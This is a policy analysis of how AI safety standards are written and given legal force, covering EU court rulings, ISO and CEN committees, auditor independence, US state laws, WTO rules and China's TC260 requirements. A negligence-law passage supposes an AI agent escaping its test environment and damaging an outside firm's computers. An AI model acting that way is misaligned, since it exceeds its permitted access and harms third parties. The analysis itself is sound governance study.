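Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, and the Commission refused. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice annulled the refusal. It held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, so there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. By the Commission's reasoning, the ruling has applied to EN 18286 since the Commission cited that standard in October 2026.

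The two sides drew different conclusions. The applicants' lawyers said the judgment would require a complete reset of the European system, according to Euronews (2024). In *Copyright protection of harmonized standards not in question*, CEN and CENELEC stressed that the Court had not followed its Advocate General, who had argued that harmonised standards should have no copyright protection. On their reading, free access to a standard does not necessarily include the right to copy or distribute it. *Is it really all about the money?*, an academic article on the case, predicts profound consequences for the standards bodies because they rely on sales.

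The dispute then reached ISO and IEC when the Commission decided on 27 September 2024 to grant access to international standards that belong to them. On 6 December they asked the EU's General Court to annul that decision. Their three grounds, listed in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-631/24* (2025), are that the Commission should have consulted them, assessed separately whether the public interest extends to international standards, and considered the effect on international relations. There was no public sign of a judgment by early December 2026.

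A ruling about cigarettes has since weakened their position on the second ground. A Dutch anti-smoking foundation wanted to check whether filter cigarettes kept within EU emission limits, and the directive that sets the limits refers to measurement methods in ISO standards. On 21 April 2026 the Court of Justice held that the foundation must have free access to those standards (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes*, 2026). The case differs from that of ISO and IEC because the directive made the ISO methods compulsory, while companies can choose not to follow a harmonised standard.

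The Court also held that the EU must bear the cost of free access, particularly where intellectual property rights protect the standards. Who pays may matter more to ISO and IEC than the principle of free access. CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the judgment and said that it did not affect copyright.

Where the money comes from also affects the risk of capture. Standards have many buyers, who have no say over the drafts, so sales are a fairly independent source of income. Free access makes the finished law more open, but it could reduce sales. Standards bodies might then raise membership fees, which would make it harder for small organisations to help write the standards, or ask for more public money, which would give the Commission more influence.

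### Civil society and poorer countries

The rules on who may take part differ a good deal.

| Body | Civil society | Poorer countries |
|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | Through national bodies, or as liaison organisations without a vote | Same vote as any other participating country |
| JTC 21 | Four EU-funded organisations without a vote, and others through national bodies | No vote for countries outside the European system |
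| International network of institutes | No membership | Kenya is one of ten members |
| Frontier Model Forum | Can advise, but has no board seat | All six members are American companies |

ISO's formal voting rules are easily the best of these for poorer countries, since India's vote counts as much as that of the United States. But a vote gives a country less influence if it can't send anyone to the drafting meetings, and no public figures show how many of SC 42's active drafters come from poorer countries. Kenya has a closer view of model testing than almost any other African country, but as one member out of ten it can hardly represent all the countries left out.

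Civil society is better represented in Europe than at ISO. The four funded organisations represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers. They have no automatic right to attend ISO and IEC meetings, so they can miss the early stages of an international text that later comes to JTC 21. A 2004 study of ISO, which Corporate Europe Observatory cites for lack of anything newer, found that non-governmental organisations made up 3% of participants. The share on AI committees could be quite different now.

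The institutes and the Forum offer civil society groups advice sessions, public comments or research grants, but no vote. This may be enough for a short technical guide, because a good comment can correct a mistake whoever sends it. Participation without a vote is a weaker basis for deciding how much risk the public should accept.

### Do formal rules help if only large firms can attend?

Defenders of the standards bodies argue that fixed rules on comments, votes and appeals prevent capture. Critics reply that the rules offer little protection if only large companies can afford to use them. The evidence suggests that the rules protect the final vote fairly well but are rather poor at protecting the drafting.

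Controlling the vote looks hard for a single company, both in SC 42 and in Europe. Blocking an SC 42 draft can take thirteen countries, so a company would have to win over about that many national committees to block one, and many more to get one approved against opposition. In Europe, national members rejected the first version of EN 18286 even though the working group had agreed on it unanimously.

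Drafting is much easier to influence because so few people do it. A former participant from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties told Corporate Europe Observatory that the process often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions, and that a company that submits its internal policy can shape how everyone else approaches the draft. Newcomers are also at a disadvantage. One expert from a non-profit needed nine months just to get access to the documents.

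A later vote can remove a bad requirement but cannot easily add one that nobody drafted, which may be the most important gap in the protection. The expert who sits on both committees said that ISO and IEC documents on AI often remained recommendations because requirements cost industry money. If that is right, companies could keep a rule weak without winning a vote, as long as they kept stricter versions from being put to one.

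Still, the rules are worth having. They gave opponents of ISO/IEC 42001 a place to object and the Commission a chance to refuse. They also leave a public record, unlike the Frontier Model Forum's drafting. But the formal system has too few people with the time and money to use the rules on behalf of anyone other than a large firm.

### Funded seats, open drafts and independent evaluators

The EU already pays for some of those people. Its grants to the four organisations total about €4.2 million a year on average: €1.65 million for small businesses, €1.37 million for consumers, €833,000 for environmental groups and €366,000 for trade unions. The grants have to cover all their standards work, from toys to machinery, and AI is only a small part of it.

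The funding has secured leadership roles as well as attendance. Small Business Standards, one of the four, runs the JTC 21 working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the task group on inclusiveness. Funded representatives can therefore gain influence without a vote, although the environmental coalition mostly monitors the work on AI. More funding for drafting time would probably achieve more than additional seats, since few members write anything.

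Universities could help at low cost. White and Larsson (2025) report in *Standards development for the EU AI Act* that Lund University has supported membership of a Swedish standards committee, and that any Lund employee can use this membership to get involved. They also think academics should receive recognition for such work. Without it, a researcher who spends two years on a standard may have little to show a hiring committee.

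CEN and CENELEC invite public comments only at the enquiry stage, when the main choices are already in the text. Publishing earlier drafts would help people who can't attend meetings, as NIST's open consultations do, but it might reduce sales of the standards and make companies less willing to contribute. Publishing each expert's employer and each consultant's clients seems a better first step, because it would cost very little and show whether industry has a majority on JTC 21.

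None of this would protect the people who test models, because a developer usually pays its own evaluators or at least chooses them. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Garcia and Siegel Singh, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse between developers and evaluators. It would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards and collect fees from developers that opted in. It would also assign an auditor to each audit, so that a firm could not win business by promising an easy pass. New auditing firms would get steadier income.

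The neutral assignment of auditors is the most useful part of the plan, because pooled fees alone would still let a developer pick the most lenient firm on the list. But participation would be voluntary, so a developer could leave after a bad result, and the clearinghouse would lose both the fee and the access. The plan would work much better if public buyers or insurers accepted only audits that the clearinghouse had assigned.

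Government oversight would create another risk. Garcia and Siegel Singh, like Gadinis, warn that federal agencies have become less independent. A president who could dismiss the head of the clearinghouse might influence which firms it accredited, and so gain influence over every audit. Fixed accreditation criteria, random assignment of audits among qualified firms and a public record of both would limit that power. Auditors would also need the right to publish their main findings, because otherwise outsiders could not see pressure from a developer or a president.

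## How a norm gains force at home and abroad

Most of the bodies that write AI safety norms have no power to enforce them. A voluntary norm starts to bind when a legislature cites it, a public buyer writes it into a contract, a customer demands a certificate of compliance, or a judge uses it to decide whether a company was careful enough. Several American states have cited AI standards in law, with mixed results. Colorado named NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 in 2024 but dropped them two years later. California and New York have not named any standard.

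### How voluntary texts become binding

A legislature can require companies to follow a standard or reward those that do. The EU rewards them with a presumption of conformity. Some American states have offered a legal defence, under which a company that has broken the law can escape liability if, among other things, it followed a recognised framework. Following the standard or framework remains voluntary in both cases, but ignoring it becomes riskier.

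A law that cites the "latest version" of a document can keep up with the technology, but whoever edits the document can then change what the law rewards. If lawmakers cite a fixed version, they keep control but may end up rewarding obsolete practice.

Public buyers can go further than a legal defence does by requiring contractors to follow a standard. NIST's Special Publication 800-171 is guidance on protecting sensitive government information on contractors' computers. The US Defense Department made following it a condition of contracts that involve such information, and in November 2025 it began phasing in a requirement that contractors show they comply. A similar clause could give force to NIST's security overlays for AI, if NIST finishes them.

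Private customers can do the same by demanding an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. A supplier that promises to keep its certificate and then loses it has broken a contract, even though no law mentions the standard. This works best for large customers. A bank can put conditions on a software supplier, but a small firm that buys access to a frontier model on standard terms has little power to do so.

Courts can use a standard that no law or contract mentions. In an American negligence case, a published standard is evidence of what careful companies do, but it doesn't settle whether the defendant took reasonable care. In the classic example, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats lost their coal barges in a storm that working radios would have warned the crews about. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt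 an available precaution.

Suppose an AI agent leaves its test environment and damages an outside firm's computers. The practices that NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October 2026 recommend limiting an agent's network connections, and the firm could cite them to show that the developer knew of a suitable precaution. The developer could cite its certificate in response. Neither document would decide the case, and it is still largely unsettled how courts will treat AI standards. A plaintiff could also use a developer's own framework against it if the developer did less than it promised, which gives company lawyers a reason to keep such frameworks vague.

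### California and New York: the developer chooses

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each of these developers must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which must describe its approach to incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

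The act names no standards body and doesn't define "industry-consensus". A developer could probably satisfy this clause by saying that it follows the Frontier Model Forum's reports and has decided against ISO/IEC 42001. Documents from the planned Standards Authority would presumably count too. In California, then, an industry group's norms have the same legal standing as a formal standard, and each applies only if the developer chooses to follow it.

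Once a company writes a norm into its framework, however, breaking that norm violates state law. The act as passed sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. A company can still change its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It might also keep its more ambitious promises in a separate document, although the act's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk could still apply to them.

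SB 53 has a second way of giving outside norms legal force, but only for reporting serious incidents. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal text instead of California's reporting rules. If it fails to meet the federal standards, it violates the act, even if the federal agency wrote them as voluntary advice.

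The October practices, an obvious candidate, probably don't qualify in their present form because they set no deadline for reporting critical safety incidents. California requires developers to report these within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. NIST could fix this by adding a deadline. Companies that opted in would then face penalties in California for violating a guidance document that NIST can revise without a vote.

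New York copied much of this. Governor Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses almost the same words about standards and best practices, but requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. It also allows the state to designate federal guidance on incident reporting, which would be harder to do than in California because New York's normal deadline is 72 hours.

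New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, including for breaking its own framework. The main duties cover only companies with revenue above $500 million, so a first fine would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Bad publicity may deter a developer more than the fine.

New York added an institution that California lacks, a new office in the Department of Financial Services that will administer the act. Large developers will pay the office's costs in proportional shares. They must also file a disclosure statement every two years to operate a frontier model in the state. Industry funds the office, as it funds FINRA, but the money goes to a public agency.

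### Texas and Colorado: named frameworks

Texas and Colorado did name established bodies. The table compares the five state laws.

| Law | Texts it refers to | Their effect | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (2025) | No named text; standards and industry practice in general | Developer explains how it approaches them | In force |
| New York RAISE Act (final version 2026) | No named text; almost the same wording | Developer explains in detail how it handles them | Starts 1 January 2027 |
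| Texas HB 149 (2025) | NIST's generative AI profile, or another recognised framework | Part of a defence | In force |
| Colorado SB 24-205 (2024) | NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or another recognised framework | Guide for risk programmes and part of a defence | Replaced from 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (2026) | None | None | Due to start 1 January 2027 |

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, or HB 149, bans certain intentional uses of AI, such as encouraging people to harm themselves or discriminating unlawfully. A company isn't liable if it discovers its own violation in one of several ways. An internal review is one of them, but only if the company "substantially complies" with the most recent version of NIST's generative AI profile or another nationally or internationally recognised framework. ISO/IEC 42001 would probably qualify, although the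 act doesn't mention it.

The defence gives companies only limited reason to follow NIST. A company that finds the violation through red teaming or a user's complaint is protected without following any framework. Every defendant also starts with a presumption that it used reasonable care, and has 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue. Because most of the bans apply only to intentional conduct, a company with an ordinary bug in its product may never need the defence.

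Texas also accepted any later federal changes when it cited the "most recent version". The White House has already told NIST to remove certain subjects from its main framework. If NIST also removed subjects from the generative AI profile, the conditions for the Texas defence would change without a vote in Texas.

The Colorado General Assembly (2024) gave the established bodies a larger role. Its law required companies that used "high-risk" AI in decisions such as hiring and lending to run a risk management programme. The programme had to be reasonable, "considering" the latest version of NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. A company could also use a separate legal defence if it found and fixed its violation and complied with both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or with an equivalent. The law includes no explanation of why the defence required both texts when one was enough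 for the programme. The defence applied only against the attorney general, so it wouldn't have protected a company from a private lawsuit under another law.

Companies probably never had to use it. Lawmakers postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, and xAI challenged it in federal court. The attorney general then agreed not to enforce the law until the court had ruled on xAI's request for an injunction, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). On 14 May 2026 Governor Polis signed a replacement, which both houses had passed by large majorities.

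The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the risk programmes and annual impact assessments. Companies must instead tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them, explain bad outcomes, and offer human review where commercially reasonable. The act mentions neither NIST nor ISO, since it no longer requires the processes their documents describe. Complying with the act is no defence under other laws.

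Davis Wright Tremaine attributes the change to pressure from industry, the lawsuit and the governor's long-standing complaint about a "complex compliance regime". The two frameworks lost their legal role in Colorado because the duty they supported was unpopular, and there is no sign that anyone thought they were technically poor. ISO/IEC 42001 still appears in at least one state law, Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025, which uses similar wording for AI systems that control critical infrastructure.

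The states that named established bodies were mostly regulating ordinary business uses of AI, for which NIST and ISO had finished documents. California and New York were regulating frontier developers, for whom no formal standard existed. They reasonably left the choice of norm open, but as a result neither state can easily fault a developer for choosing a weak one. California's law may become more specific, because from January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the act's definitions in light of "widely accepted national and international standards", among other things.

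### The WTO rule on international standards

Trade law gives governments a reason to prefer some bodies' standards over others. Under Article 2.4 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a member that writes a technical regulation must use relevant international standards "as a basis" if they exist or are nearly finished. It may depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, such as safety or national security. If a regulation serves such an aim and follows an international standard, a WTO panel will presume that it creates no unnecessary obstacle to trade unless the other side proves otherwise.

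The rule decided a dispute between Peru and the EU. The EU once allowed only one European species of fish to be sold as "sardines". Peru pointed to an international food standard that let sellers use the name for other species too, with a qualifier such as "Pacific". In 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled for Peru because the EU hadn't based its regulation on that standard. It also held that the complaining country has to prove the standard would have achieved the regulation's aims.

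A later case concerned which bodies' standards count as international. Mexico argued that American rules on "dolphin-safe" tuna labels should have followed a standard from a regional dolphin conservation agreement. The Appellate Body disagreed in 2012, because new countries could join the agreement only if the existing parties agreed by consensus to invite them. A body whose members can keep others out isn't open to all WTO members, so its standards aren't international for this purpose.

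ISO, IEC and the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU) pass this test fairly easily. IEEE is a harder case because its members are individuals and companies. The United States has long argued that an open process is enough, while the EU tends to favour bodies with national members.

Guidance from a safety institute would probably not count as an international standard under trade law. AISI and CAISI each belong to one government. Their international network has ten members, and there is no public sign that other countries can join just by applying, so it looks much like the dolphin agreement. Standards from an American self-regulator would probably not count either, since its members would be companies and foreign standards bodies would have no right to join. Thomas's design would make the problem worse because it gives foreign developers no vote. However good such a body's standards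 were, trade law would not require other countries to build on them. Those countries could still adopt the standards voluntarily, and the body could submit its text to ISO.

The rule's practical effect on frontier AI is small for now. SC 42 has no finished standard for testing frontier models, so governments have little to use as a basis. In addition, the agreement covers goods, but most customers use frontier models over the internet, which looks more like a service. The WTO's agreement on services has a weaker rule, under which international standards are taken into account in judging certain national measures if the bodies that set them meet the same test of open membership. Enforcement is also weak. The Appellate Body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019, so a country that loses before a panel can often block the result by appealing.

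### Who belongs, and where China takes part

Membership is the simplest measure of a body's formal reach.

| Body | Members | China |
|---|---|---|
| ITU | 194 states, and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations | Member |
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | 49 participating countries in September 2025 | Votes |
| International network of safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Not a member |
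| Frontier Model Forum | Six American companies | No Chinese member |

The bodies with the most members have done the least on frontier AI. ITU, ISO and IEC, for example, recently worked together to map the standards for checking whether images and other media are authentic, and to produce guidance for regulators. They also started a series of AI standards summits in New Delhi in October 2024.

ISO and ITU matter most to countries that have no AI safety institute of their own. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, August 2025) reported that no African country had a dedicated institute, although Kenya already belonged to the international network of institutes. Only 26.8% of the African states in its data showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. The paper proposes an African institute and an annual forum under the African Union. Without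 institutions like these, African countries could vote on an ISO text about model testing but would have few specialists of their own to judge it.

China is in a different position because it has the specialists and the models. It votes in SC 42, but the institutes that test American models work together without it. Fort's proposal for a separate group with the United States and China would partly fill this gap.

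China has also written its own standards, and some are more exact than their Western counterparts. In February 2024 its cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published basic security requirements for generative AI services. A provider must keep at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. In the main manual test, reviewers sample at least 1,000 of these questions and must find at least 90% of the answers acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of sampled questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

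An engineer could run most of these tests from the text, and the document sets pass marks, unlike ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework. But the tests mostly concern what a chatbot says. They cover risks ranging from discrimination and commercial secrets to political content, such as incitement to overthrow the state. Other governments would probably not want to copy the political tests. A high pass rate is also weak evidence of whether a model could help with a cyberattack. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, discusses misuse and loss of control, but it is guidance without comparable pass marks.

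The requirements in TC260's document have force because companies must pass a security assessment and register before offering many kinds of public chatbot in China, and they use the document to prepare. It became a recommended national standard, GB/T 45654, in 2025. China's standard on labelling AI-generated content, GB 45438, is compulsory and took effect in September 2025, while ISO's project on Content Credentials was still unfinished. A country that wants a rule before the international standard is ready has to write its own, and may see little reason to change it later.

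China has proposed new international bodies too. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang called for a World AI Cooperation Organization, and the government suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. Under the action plan that China published at the same time, the new organisation would add a political forum, while ITU, ISO and IEC would continue to draft most technical standards. Keeping that work in the existing bodies makes sense for China, which already has votes in all three.

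Some contact takes place outside the formal bodies. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation. Contributors came from Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, Britain's national standards body and SaferAI, among others. The report calls for much the same measures as Western institutes have called for: dangerous-capability tests before deployment, thresholds set in advance, and coordinated evaluations that give comparable results across countries.

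Qiao and colleagues also assessed 24 countries' readiness to govern frontier AI. Most had institutions in place but were weaker on testing, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The report doesn't represent any government's position, but it suggests that Chinese and Western experts could agree on testing methods more easily than their governments could agree on access to models.

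### The international statements of autumn 2026

Political interest in common standards rose sharply in the autumn of 2026. Stan reports that the EU and 21 national governments appealed on 22 September for countries to oversee the most advanced AI together. The next day, Sam Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, and he asked for national and international standards. OpenAI had also asked the US government to lead a global effort on standards for AI systems that improve themselves. Support for "international standards" can therefore mean support for anything from a text that every country votes on to an American one that others adopt.

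The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the text has no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google and Meta did not sign. Neither did the United States or China, the two countries with the most advanced developers, so the Call depends mainly on the companies that joined.

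On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). This was the broadest of the three appeals, but it was not binding. The UN already has a scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly set up in August 2025, but the panel assesses evidence rather than writing standards.

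News reports of the three initiatives don't name a body to draft the technical standards. Leaving this open probably made it easier for governments to sign, since those that want oversight may disagree about whether ISO, the institutes or a new organisation should do the work. It also means no committee has a mandate or a deadline to start drafting. A full ISO standard normally takes at least 18 months, so a framework that meets Guterres's target of November 2027 would have to draw mostly on existing texts.
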